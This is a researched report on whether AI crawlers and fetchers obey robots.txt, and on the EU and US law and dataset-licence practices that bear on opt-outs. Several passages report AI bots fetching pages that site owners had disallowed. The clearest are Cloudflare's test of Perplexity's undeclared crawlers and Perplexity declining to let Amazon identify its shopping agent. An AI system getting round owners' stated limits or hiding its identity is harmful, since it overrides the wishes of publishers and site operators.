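ChatGPT-User's compliance with robots.txt varied with how much of a site the file closed. When Liu and colleagues closed a whole site and told ChatGPT to visit it, the crawler read robots.txt and stopped. At Duke, its compliance score was 1.000 when the whole site was closed, but 0.131 when one section remained open.

In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues used robots.txt to allow ChatGPT-User on their own site except in one directory, then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. According to their server log for 28 March 2025, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and fetched the forbidden page within the same second. At the time, OpenAI was still telling website owners that they could use robots.txt to opt out.

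These results would make sense if ChatGPT-User respected a ban on a whole site but not a ban on part of one. GPTBot showed a similar pattern at Duke, scoring 0.305 under limited access and 1.000 under the total ban, whereas ClaudeBot scored 1.000 under both. The evidence is weak because each team used only one or two sites and none set out to test this idea. A software fault or a deliberate policy would explain the results equally well. If the pattern is real, an owner who wanted to keep only a members' area private had less protection than one who closed the whole site.

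Cui and colleagues also looked for indirect evidence that ChatGPT disobeyed robots.txt. In May 2024 they asked it for current prices and rankings from five websites that had disallowed ChatGPT-User, and it answered correctly between 36% and 60% of the time, depending on the site. They took this as a sign that ChatGPT had read the pages, although it could have found some of the answers in a search index or on other websites.

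The researchers then checked whether models had memorised text from sites that disallowed AI crawlers. They gave each model a sentence from an article and asked for the next one. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro produced a close match for 112 of 1,796 sentences, more than any other model. But for Gemini and the other closed models, the researchers included words from the correct sentence in the prompt and instructed the model to use them, which made a close match much easier. The 1,796 sentences also dated from before 10 May 2023, and OpenAI didn't publish instructions for blocking GPTBot until that August. Even a model that had memorised one of these articles may have learned it from a copy collected before the site disallowed AI crawlers.

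### Figures from companies that sell bot controls

The academic tests cover a few dozen websites and end in early 2025. Newer and larger counts come from companies with something to sell.

TollBit monitors AI bots for publishers. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) appears on a website that also offers publishers a paywall for bots and a way to license their articles to AI companies. Both products are more attractive if robots.txt doesn't work. Its published figures have changed a great deal in two years:

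| Period | Figure | What TollBit counted |
|---|---:|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 3.3% | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt |
| Late 2025 | About 30% | AI bot scrapes that broke a robots.txt rule |
| First half of 2026 | About 15% | AI page fetchers that reached disallowed addresses on European sites |

The first two figures come from TollBit (2025). The third comes from TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, which also reports that ChatGPT-User ignored robots.txt up to 42% of the time. One publishing executive told Digiday that robots.txt was currently useless.

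The rise to 30% could have happened without bots behaving any worse. TollBit's percentages for 2024 and 2025 are shares of AI bot traffic, and many websites were adding bans during this period. A bot that had always ignored robots.txt could keep fetching the same pages and commit more violations each quarter as websites put more of those pages off limits. Growth in user-triggered fetching would also raise the percentage, since the bots that do it are among the least obedient.

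The 15% for 2026 doesn't show that things have improved either, because Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* describes it as a share of identified page fetchers, whereas the earlier percentages were shares of requests. In the same report, ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and the search company You.com's Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had disallowed them by name. This shows publishers how widespread the problem is, but it counts a site where a bot broke the rules once the same as one where it did so a thousand times.

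A bot can look more compliant than it is when few sites disallow it in robots.txt. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) points out that a bot can't violate a rule that nobody has written. Only 9% of the European sites disallowed Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, so it had fewer rules to break in Europe.

TollBit's 2026 report drew on 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Bots ignored robots.txt almost three times as often on the median European site as on the median North American one. TollBit also found that AI bots scraped European sites more heavily, but Cloudflare and the bot-blocking company DataDome told Digiday that their own data did not show that gap. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news media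 association INMA, suggested that the mix of publishers among TollBit's customers might explain some of its findings.

Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports almost the opposite of TollBit, with bots following robots.txt at a rate of 98.5% across more than 5,000 websites that use the company's tracking products. Known Agents also sells a service that keeps a customer's robots.txt up to date, so it gains if people believe the file works.

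TollBit and Known Agents measure different traffic. TollBit's figures cover AI bots, while search engines and marketing tools account for more than 40% of the bot traffic that Known Agents records. AI assistants, the category that includes ChatGPT-User, account for 3.8%. A very high compliance rate is also easy to reach if every request for a permitted page counts as following the rules. On a site that disallows bots from 2% of its pages, a bot that never reads robots.txt and fetches pages at random would still follow the rules 98% of the time.

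### When a person asks for the page

In July 2025 the owner of a website about plagiarism found that ChatGPT had reworked one of his columns, although he had disallowed GPTBot nearly two years earlier. Plagiarism Today's *ChatGPT Ignores Robots.txt, Rehashes My Column* (2025) treats this as a failure of robots.txt. But OpenAI may not have broken any rule, because GPTBot is only its training crawler and the site had not disallowed ChatGPT-User.

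Naming ChatGPT-User might not help him today either. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed its commitment that this bot would comply with robots.txt. OpenAI now explains that because a user initiates these visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply", as quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI still tells advertisers that its crawlers respect the file and stop immediately when a site disallows them.

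Other companies differ on whether bots that fetch pages at a user's request obey robots.txt, PPC Land reports. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, says its Perplexity-User bot generally ignores the file. In March 2026 Google added a new bot, Google-Agent, to its list of user-triggered fetchers, which it said generally ignore the file too. Anthropic says all three of its bots, including Claude-User, respect it.

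The companies that ignore robots.txt compare their fetchers to web browsers. Nobody expects Chrome to check the file before it opens a page, because a person has chosen to go there. When someone asks ChatGPT to summarize an article at a given address, ChatGPT-User fetches a page that the person could have opened in a browser. The convention also predates this kind of software, and Liu and colleagues note that the robots.txt standard does not clearly cover it.

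Publishers reply that fetchers, unlike browsers, often don't bring them a reader. Brent Maynard of Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, told Digiday that the danger for publishers is partly "that the visit never happens". ChatGPT supplies less than 0.2% of the traffic to the 6,000 independent publishers that work with the advertising company Raptive. On European sites, TollBit counted one human visitor from an AI app for every 179 visits by AI bots. A publisher that relies on advertising or subscriptions can lose income when readers don't visit, even if no company trains a model on its articles.

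The comparison with a browser is convincing when the user picks the page, but much less so when the user only asks a question and the software chooses which sites to read. That user may not even notice the publisher's name in the answer. OpenAI's exception covers both cases, but one limited to addresses that users supply would fit the argument better.

Publishers also can't be sure that a page fetched to answer a user's question will stay out of training data. Liu and colleagues point out that the text could enter indirectly if a company trains its models on users' conversations. The two purposes are especially hard to separate at Meta. In the researchers' tests, Meta's assistant used the same bot names as its training crawler, so a site owner could not refuse one by name without refusing the other.

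Under OpenAI's change, site owners can still block OAI-SearchBot, but this removes their sites from ChatGPT's search answers. Disallowing ChatGPT-User reduces visibility less but may have no effect. Search Engine Journal observes that owners who disallow both have given up visibility for a control that OpenAI may not honour. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton estimated in an earlier paper that blocking AI crawlers reduced total traffic by 23%, but in April 2026 they revised the estimate to about 7% of weekly traffic. PPC Land reports that data on human browsing also showed a decline, so the lost traffic was not all from bots.

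The dispute also affects the statistics. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. That is the right measure for publishers who want to know whether bots followed their wishes. But ChatGPT-User's fetches of disallowed pages in March 2025 also broke OpenAI's stated rule, while those since December 2025 have not. Measuring whether AI companies keep their word requires counting the two kinds of bypass separately.

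### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare said its customers had disallowed Perplexity's bots but still found Perplexity using their pages. To check, Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers described what was on the pages. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

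Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was also using crawlers that did not identify themselves. It estimated that these made 3 to 6 million requests a day across its network, in addition to 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared bots. When Cloudflare repeated the test with ChatGPT, the ChatGPT-User bot read robots.txt and stopped crawling. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

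Perplexity rejected the accusation, and a spokesman called Cloudflare's post a sales pitch. In a longer reply, the company said Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a service that runs web browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also defended its own fetching, saying its software visits a page when a user's question requires it and does not keep the contents for training.

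This last argument could excuse the visits to the test sites, since a person had asked about them, but it would not explain why a bot made them without giving Perplexity's name. The argument about BrowserBase, if correct, would account for most of the 3 to 6 million daily requests, but outsiders would need the companies' traffic records to check it. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Cloudflare had introduced a system for charging AI crawlers the month before, and Perplexity's product depends on reading current web pages. Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages from sites that were closed to all bots, but much weaker evidence of how often it did so.

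## Does ignoring a website's opt-out break the law?

It can in the European Union, where a 2019 directive lets companies copy online works to analyse them unless the rights holder has objected. Copying after a valid objection can infringe copyright. The United States has no equivalent rule. Website owners there have tried using laws on digital locks, contracts and hacking, mostly without success, which usually leaves them with an ordinary copyright claim.

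### How EU law gives an opt-out force

Copying a work normally requires the rights holder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and correlations. A company that has lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose without asking.

Article 4(3) lets rights holders opt out. For works online, they must do so "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means", as quoted in a presentation by the web standards body W3C (2025).

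If a company copies photographs from a French cooking website to train a model and the photographer has said nothing, Article 4 probably permits the copying. If the photographer has validly reserved their rights, the exception doesn't apply, and the company needs a licence or another exception. The reservation doesn't physically stop the crawler, but the photographer can sue for infringement if the company ignores it.

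Article 3 of the directive contains a separate exception for scientific research, and rights holders can't opt out of that one.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also requires companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Under Article 53(1)(c), the policy must include a way to identify and respect Article 4(3) opt-outs. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) says that the Commission's AI Office supervises this duty and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, a company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market. A fine doesn't compensate the photographer,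 who still has to bring a separate copyright claim.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 53 doesn't mention robots.txt, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, does. According to Open Future (2026), a European digital policy group, the code's copyright chapter commits signatories to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. It also commits them to complying with other machine-readable opt-outs if a standards body has adopted them or an EU process has produced general agreement on them.

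Cooper says the signatories include most of the largest American and European model companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made no promise about robots.txt, and Meta refused to sign. Refusing doesn't remove the duty in Article 53, because the AI Office supervises every provider. Meta has to show in some other way that it respects opt-outs.

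The robots.txt commitment is meant to protect reservations against text and data mining, so it fits training crawlers such as GPTBot much better than user-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User.

The Commission has made slow progress on the other kinds of opt-out. It ran a consultation until January 2026 and planned to publish a list of agreed formats and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. But participants disagreed at the first workshop in June, and the Commission postponed the second. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026), which takes the technology industry's side, argues that none of the seven candidates is suitable. Markers inside image files, for example, are easy to alter, and websites routinely strip them when compressing pictures.

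Robots.txt is currently the only opt-out format that the Code names, but relying on it alone leaves out artists whose work appears on sites they don't control. The Commission is finishing a study of a central registry that might help them. Software would recognise a registered work from its content, so the opt-out would apply wherever a copy appeared.

### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION after it downloaded one of his pictures from a stock photo agency's website. LAION was building a dataset of image links and downloaded the picture to check it against a text description. The agency's terms prohibited "automated programs" from downloading or scraping, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The courts in Hamburg had to consider whether these terms were machine-readable, since they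 were written in ordinary English.

The directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate opt-out. Germany's version, reproduced in Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?*, requires them for works online, so whether an opt-out is machine-readable matters more there.

At a hearing in July 2024, LAION argued that an opt-out should use a standard format that crawlers can easily understand, such as robots.txt. Kneschke's side answered that digital text is readable enough, and that most authors lack the technical knowledge to use a special format, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Machine readable or not* (2024).

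Kneschke has lost twice, but the two courts disagreed about the opt-out:

- **Hamburg Regional Court, 27 September 2024.** The judges suggested that plain language could be machine-readable if technology existed that could detect it. They still dismissed the claim, because LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research.
- **Hamburg Higher Regional Court, 10 December 2025.** The judges required an opt-out that machines can interpret, which is more than detecting it. Kneschke had not shown that the agency's clause met this standard in 2021, as Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training* reports. They also agreed that the research exception covered LAION.

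Kneschke would have lost even if the agency had written a perfect robots.txt file, because nobody can opt out of the research exception. A company that downloads the same pictures to train a commercial model is making new copies, and would probably need to rely on Article 4 instead, which lets rights holders opt out.

The reference to 2021 also limits the ruling. A current language model can easily interpret a sentence that forbids automated downloading, so a similar clause might succeed against someone who scraped the site in 2026. A developer could reply that finding and interpreting the terms of millions of websites takes far more work than reading robots.txt, and that a model will sometimes misread them. The answer affects the many owners who have objected to crawling only in their terms of service.

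Courts elsewhere in Europe have also disagreed. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a Dutch court that wanted opt-outs that automated systems could detect and process in practice, and a Danish court that accepted a ban on scraping written in an ordinary web page. Neither case involved AI training. Wolters Kluwer's *Third European Court Decision on the General Purpose TDM Exception Is Out* reports that a Hungarian appeal court, in a case about a search engine, treated robots.txt as a machine-readable way to object. The publisher lost because its file allowed every search crawler. An owner who wants an opt-out to be valid across Europe is therefore safest putting it in both robots.txt and the site's terms.

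The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The Hamburg judges considered only the preparation of a dataset and left open whether the mining exception also covers training generative models.

### The EU's top court takes its first AI case

That question has reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in a case between Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, and Google. A user had asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarize a Like Company article about a singer's wish to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. The publisher sued Google over the chatbot's answer and over the alleged use of its articles in training.

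The Court has not ruled yet. On 3 November 2026 it received advice from Maciej Szpunar, one of its Advocates General, whose opinions do not bind the judges. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommended that the Court decline to answer the questions about training, partly because nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that the mining exception generally allows training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters like this are provisional.

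If the judges agree that training counts as mining, a developer may train on a work unless the rights holder has validly opted out. If they decide otherwise, the developer would need permission or another exception even if the rights holder had not opted out, so opt-outs would matter much less.

Szpunar treated live answers differently. EU law gives press publishers a separate right over the online use of their articles, and he thought a chatbot could infringe it by getting around an effective technical measure, such as a paywall, to reach an article, or by reusing the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts in an article.

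Like Company's example probably fails this test. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini's summary described a 25-metre pool and criticism from people worried about the dolphins, neither of which was in the article. Invented details make a summary worse, but they don't copy the publisher's wording.

Google had argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to their use in chatbots. Szpunar disagreed, noting that Google's bots collect pages for both search and Gemini, so a publisher that blocks them with robots.txt may become less visible in search results. Under his approach, an owner's silence permits training but isn't consent to the use of their work in chatbot answers.

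He also thought publishers would have a strong bargaining position, since chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that this overlooks the same problem with search. A publisher that blocks Google may lose most of its readers, while Google can use the next publisher's article instead. The objection is persuasive for Google, but less so for a chatbot company without a search engine.

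It is also unclear whether ignoring robots.txt would count as getting around an effective technical measure. The only example in the Court's summary is a paywall. If the judges treat robots.txt as only a request, a publisher without a paywall would have to show that the chatbot's answer was too close to its article.

### The digital lock argument in the United States

US copyright law has no counterpart to Article 4(3). A developer that copies a work without permission can argue fair use, a defence that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the work's market. An opt-out doesn't automatically defeat that defence, so website owners have looked for other laws that would make ignoring an opt-out unlawful in itself.

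Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by circumventing robots.txt. Judge Stein rejected the claim because robots.txt doesn't control access as the statute defines it. A measure controls access only if visitors have to apply some information, process or treatment to get in, such as entering a password.

Ziff Davis asked to add allegations about what OpenAI understood robots.txt to mean, how the industry treats it and how OpenAI had changed GPTBot's handling of it. Judge Stein refused. Such evidence might show that OpenAI knew it was ignoring a recognised norm, but robots.txt still didn't technically prevent GPTBot from accessing the site.

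He also dismissed an unjust enrichment claim, which alleged that OpenAI had profited unfairly from the publisher's work. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) explains that federal copyright law pre-empts such a claim, meaning it overrides state law on the same subject. Ziff Davis's ordinary infringement claims survived, although Stein paused the case for GPT-5 and several other newer models, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025).

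A login or paywall could qualify as a technological measure, and a publisher would have a much stronger claim against the operator of a crawler that broke through one.

### Website terms

Many websites forbid scraping in their terms of service. A site's owner can sue for breach of contract even if no technical barrier blocks scraping, but has to show that the scraper agreed to the terms and that the terms cover what it did. Bright Data, a company that collects and sells data from websites, has defeated such claims by two social media companies.

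Meta sued Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024, Judge Edward Chen ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. Bright Data had accounts but hadn't used them for this scraping. Meta dropped the case the following month.

X Corp., which owns the social network X, lost on different grounds in May 2024. Judge William Alsup held that copyright law pre-empted its claims about the copying and sale of public posts. X's users own the rights in what they write and give X only a non-exclusive licence. If X could use its terms to stop others from copying the posts, it would have something close to a private copyright in other people's work, without limits such as fair use. In November 2024, Alsup let X pursue amended claims that scraping had impaired its servers, a harm separate from copying.

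A newspaper that owns its articles has a better argument than X, because it isn't claiming control over other people's writing. But it can already sue for copyright infringement, and a court may decide that a contract claim about the same copying is pre-empted too. Both Bright Data rulings came from trial courts, so other judges can disagree with them.

### Unauthorised computer access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing computers without authorisation. In 2022, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, the Ninth Circuit concluded that scraping pages anyone can visit probably doesn't break this law. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states, so its rulings apply to much of the technology industry.

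Amazon's case against Perplexity looked stronger because it involved password-protected accounts. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user who has logged in. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise such tools. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user agent that would let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

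In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The judge thought Amazon's refusal mattered even if its customers had given permission, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August, focusing on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon. The case has returned to the trial court (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), where Amazon could still win on other evidence or arguments.

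This reasoning resembles OpenAI's argument that robots.txt may not apply when a user has asked for a page. But ChatGPT-User fetches pages from OpenAI's own servers, which makes it harder to say that only the user is visiting the site. A training crawler is even less like the Amazon case, since no user has asked it to do anything. Its operator would have to argue instead that the pages were public.

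The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service. Amazon avoids the problem that defeated Meta because its customers have accounts and have accepted its terms. But it might find those terms easier to enforce against its customers than against Perplexity, which may not have agreed to them.

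### Proving that someone ignored an opt-out

Kneschke could show that LAION had copied his photograph, because LAION published its dataset. Like Company had no comparable evidence about Gemini's training data. A developer that is open about its data is therefore easier to sue than one that keeps it secret, even if the secretive one has ignored more opt-outs.

The evidence is spread among several parties:

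| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | The website's operator | Which pages a bot fetched, when and under what name | Whether the name was real, and whether anyone trained on the pages |
| Published dataset | Anyone who downloads it | Whether it lists a particular work | Which developers used that entry |
| Crawl and training records | The developer | Which copies went into a model | Outsiders may need a court order to see them |
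| Model outputs | Anyone who can use the model | Whether the model reproduces a work closely | Where the developer got its copy |

Outputs can be strong evidence of copying. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, over song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce. But most works in a training set never appear in a model's outputs in recognisable form, so a photographer or small publisher who doesn't find their work there can't conclude that the developer left it out of the training set.

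The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission, the summary should include the names of the developer's crawlers, when they collected data, the large public datasets the developer used and the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

A large developer that scraped two million domains would therefore name 200,000 of them, while a small developer that scraped the same number would name only 1,000. The photographer's personal website is unlikely to appear on either list, and its absence would not prove that it wasn't scraped.

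Even a newspaper that finds its domain on the list may not be able to prove a violation. The list doesn't identify individual articles. If the newspaper opted out in July and the summary gives the crawling period as January to December, the developer may have copied everything before the opt-out. The newspaper may be able to check this in its logs if it kept them and the crawler used its real name. The logs won't help if the developer got the articles from a vendor or another website.

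The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders more, on request, about their use of works from particular domains, but this is voluntary. It says the summaries must also take account of trade secrets, and it will consider whether rights holders need other ways to get the information. EU law already lets courts order disclosure in some infringement cases, but a rights holder generally has to sue first.

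## What happens to dataset licences when data is copied and recombined?

People who copy a dataset, merge it with others or train a model on it often publish the result under looser licence terms than the original's, or under none. Withdrawing the original dataset does little to fix this, because other people still have copies.

### Who owns what in a dataset

A dataset can carry separate rights in the original works, in the annotations added to them, and in the compilation, which is the selection and arrangement of the whole. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Its creators took paragraphs from more than 500 Wikipedia articles and paid workers to write over 100,000 questions about them. Wikipedia's contributors own the paragraphs. SQuAD's creators may have rights in the questions, which are new writing,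 and in the compilation.

A dataset's creators can license only the parts they own. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. The dataset circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but the person who attached the licence didn't own the books and so couldn't give anyone permission to copy them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion.

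Fair use may be a weaker defence for copying annotations, because people write annotations such as SQuAD's questions to train models, whereas a newspaper article has another purpose. Mahari and colleagues therefore expect dataset licences to matter more for annotations than for text scraped from the web.

### What the common terms require

- **Attribution:** users who share the data must credit its source. This is easy for one dataset, but developers often train on hundreds and credit only the collection in which they found them.
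- **Non-commercial:** nobody may use the data commercially. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, point out that government use isn't commercial, so this term may not stop a police force.
- **Share-alike:** anyone who publishes an adapted version must put it under the same licence. Someone who adapts the data privately has no such duty.
- **Research-only:** users may do research with the data and nothing else. A free hobby app could satisfy a non-commercial term and still break this one.

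Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, lack the last three terms but still require people who pass the material on to include the licence text and copyright notice.

Fair use or the EU's text and data mining exceptions can make training lawful even if the dataset's licence prohibits it. It is unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data. If it doesn't, a share-alike term on the data does not affect the model's licence.

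### A dataset built from three sources

Suppose a developer builds a cooking dataset from recipes under an attribution licence, encyclopaedia articles under a share-alike licence and forum posts under a non-commercial licence. All three licences also require credit. Leaving aside fair use and similar exceptions, a user could do the following:

| Use | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model for non-commercial research and keep the data private | Yes | The user publishes nothing, so share-alike doesn't apply |
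| Give away the three sources as separate files | Yes | Each file can keep its own licence and credits |
| Publish entries that each blend an article with a forum post | No | Share-alike requires a licence that permits commercial use, and the forum posts' licence forbids it |
| Train a commercial model on all three sources | No | The forum posts are non-commercial |
| Train a commercial model on the recipes and articles | Yes | Neither licence forbids it, though the model may have to be share-alike if it counts as an adaptation |

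In the EU, the separate right that protects databases could bring share-alike duties even to the collection of separate files.

A cautious user might follow the strictest licence in a collection, as Mahari and colleagues did when classifying datasets with several licences. This works for deciding whether to use the whole collection commercially, but it doesn't help the developer who wants to publish the blended entries, because no single licence satisfies the terms of both sources.

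If the developer puts an MIT label on the combined dataset, people who download it will think they may do everything in the table. Something similar happened with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that Jewitt and colleagues found in 1,656 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. It has an Apache 2.0 label and lists 21 training datasets. Three are share-alike, and nine declare no licence, which by default leaves all rights with their owners.

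### How often the labels are missing or wrong

Mahari and colleagues traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets to fine-tune models, which means training them further for tasks such as answering questions. Annotators looked for the terms that the creators had set for the data itself, then compared them with the labels on GitHub, Papers with Code and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets.

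Depending on the site, 69% to 72% of the datasets had no licence label. The annotators searched papers and repositories, which reduced the share without a licence to 31%. Many creators had therefore set terms that didn't appear where people downloaded the data.

The annotators classed 432 of the datasets as non-commercial or academic-only. Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217, so only 93 had a label showing any such restriction. Mahari and colleagues think uploaders often mistook a licence for the accompanying code for a licence on the data. But some of the 432 restrictions are debatable. The annotators counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid training competing models on its outputs, as a non-commercial licence, even though those terms may not bind people who got the data from someone else.

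Even when a dataset's licence is labelled correctly, there can be problems with its sources. For *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) at LG AI Research built an AI agent that finds a dataset's licence and sources, then the sources of those sources. Starting from 3,612 datasets, most of them among Hugging Face's most downloaded, the agent identified 17,429 datasets, models, tools and other sources. Judged by their own licences, 2,852 datasets appeared to allow commercial use. Only 605 of these (21%) still appeared to allow it once the agent had considered their sources.

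The agent scores each item from 1 (riskiest) to 5 on criteria such as the right to modify it. On each criterion, a dataset then takes the lowest score of anything in its ancestry. UltraFeedback, which has an MIT label, looked commercially usable when assessed by itself, but it dropped to the riskiest class because its ancestors include web pages from Common Crawl and text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.

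LG's scoring system rates web-crawled data as high risk, so the 21% partly reflects LG's caution about whether fair use covers such data, which courts are still deciding. A judge who accepted fair use might clear many of the datasets that the agent rejected. The figure is better read as the share of datasets with a clean chain of permissions than as the share that is lawful to use.

The agent also examined 25,266 direct links between a dataset and one of its ingredients. In 9,905 cases, or 39%, somebody seemed to have redistributed the material in breach of its terms or the owner's rights. Most of these involved material that nobody had permission to redistribute, while 1,637 involved conditions such as share-alike. In a test on 216 datasets, the agent identified ingredients with 81% accuracy, compared with 64% for trained lawyers. LG AI Research says in *About NEXUS* that it can't guarantee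 the results, although lawyers check them.

### What survives training

Two audits from 2026 looked at what happens to dataset licences when developers train models on the data. The first, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), covered only permissive licences, whose conditions are the easiest to meet. Of the 1,015 permissively labelled datasets checked, 96.5% lacked the full licence text. The researchers then followed 58 links to models from the few datasets with complete paperwork. In 16 cases (28%), the model's files included the dataset's copyright notice. The sample was small, and the researchers searched for the notice's exact wording, so a model page that credited the dataset in other words counted as a failure.

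In July 2026, the same group traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. Where all three had a recognisable licence, share-alike terms lasted to the end of the chain in 4.7% of cases and permissive terms in 95.1%. Developers dropped terms more often between the dataset and the model than between the model and the application. For example, the wukong100m dataset prohibits commercial use and adaptations, but none of the 89 models trained on it carried those restrictions.

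The 95.1% doesn't show that developers take more care with permissive licences. Many developers put a permissive label on everything, so one who never looked at the dataset's licence would usually match a permissive one by accident. Popular datasets are also counted many times, and Wikipedia's dataset alone begins 4,849 of the chains. A missing share-alike label breaches the dataset's licence only if the model counts as an adaptation of the dataset.

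Labels can mislead auditors too. The July audit records ImageNet-1K, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, as having no declared licence. But Peng and colleagues quote ImageNet terms that allow only non-commercial research and education. A developer who relied on the label would miss this restriction.

All these chains come from the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that declare their training data. We can't tell from the audits whether developers who disclose their data are more careful about licences than others or just reveal more of their mistakes.

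### Why withdrawing a dataset doesn't recall it

In April 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs for face recognition. Researchers at Duke University took down DukeMTMC, which contained video for tracking people across several cameras. Critics had objected to how the creators collected the images and how others were using them.

Peng and colleagues studied 946 papers that cited the withdrawn datasets MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a third face dataset that remained available, or versions of any of the three. Their sample covered about a fifth of the papers citing each withdrawn dataset. In 2020, the year after the withdrawals, papers in the sample used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample was representative, the full totals for that year were about 270 and 365.

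Taking down a dataset removes one download page but not the copies that already exist. After its takedown, MS-Celeb-1M remained available on a file-sharing site and the Internet Archive. Five derived datasets still contained its images, and 20 GitHub repositories offered models trained on it. Deleting photographs doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them.

DukeMTMC also survived mainly through derived datasets. Peng and colleagues couldn't find the original, but two derived datasets still contained its images. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) cites a count of more than 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal. Of these, 116 used derivatives, so removing every copy of the original would not have affected them.

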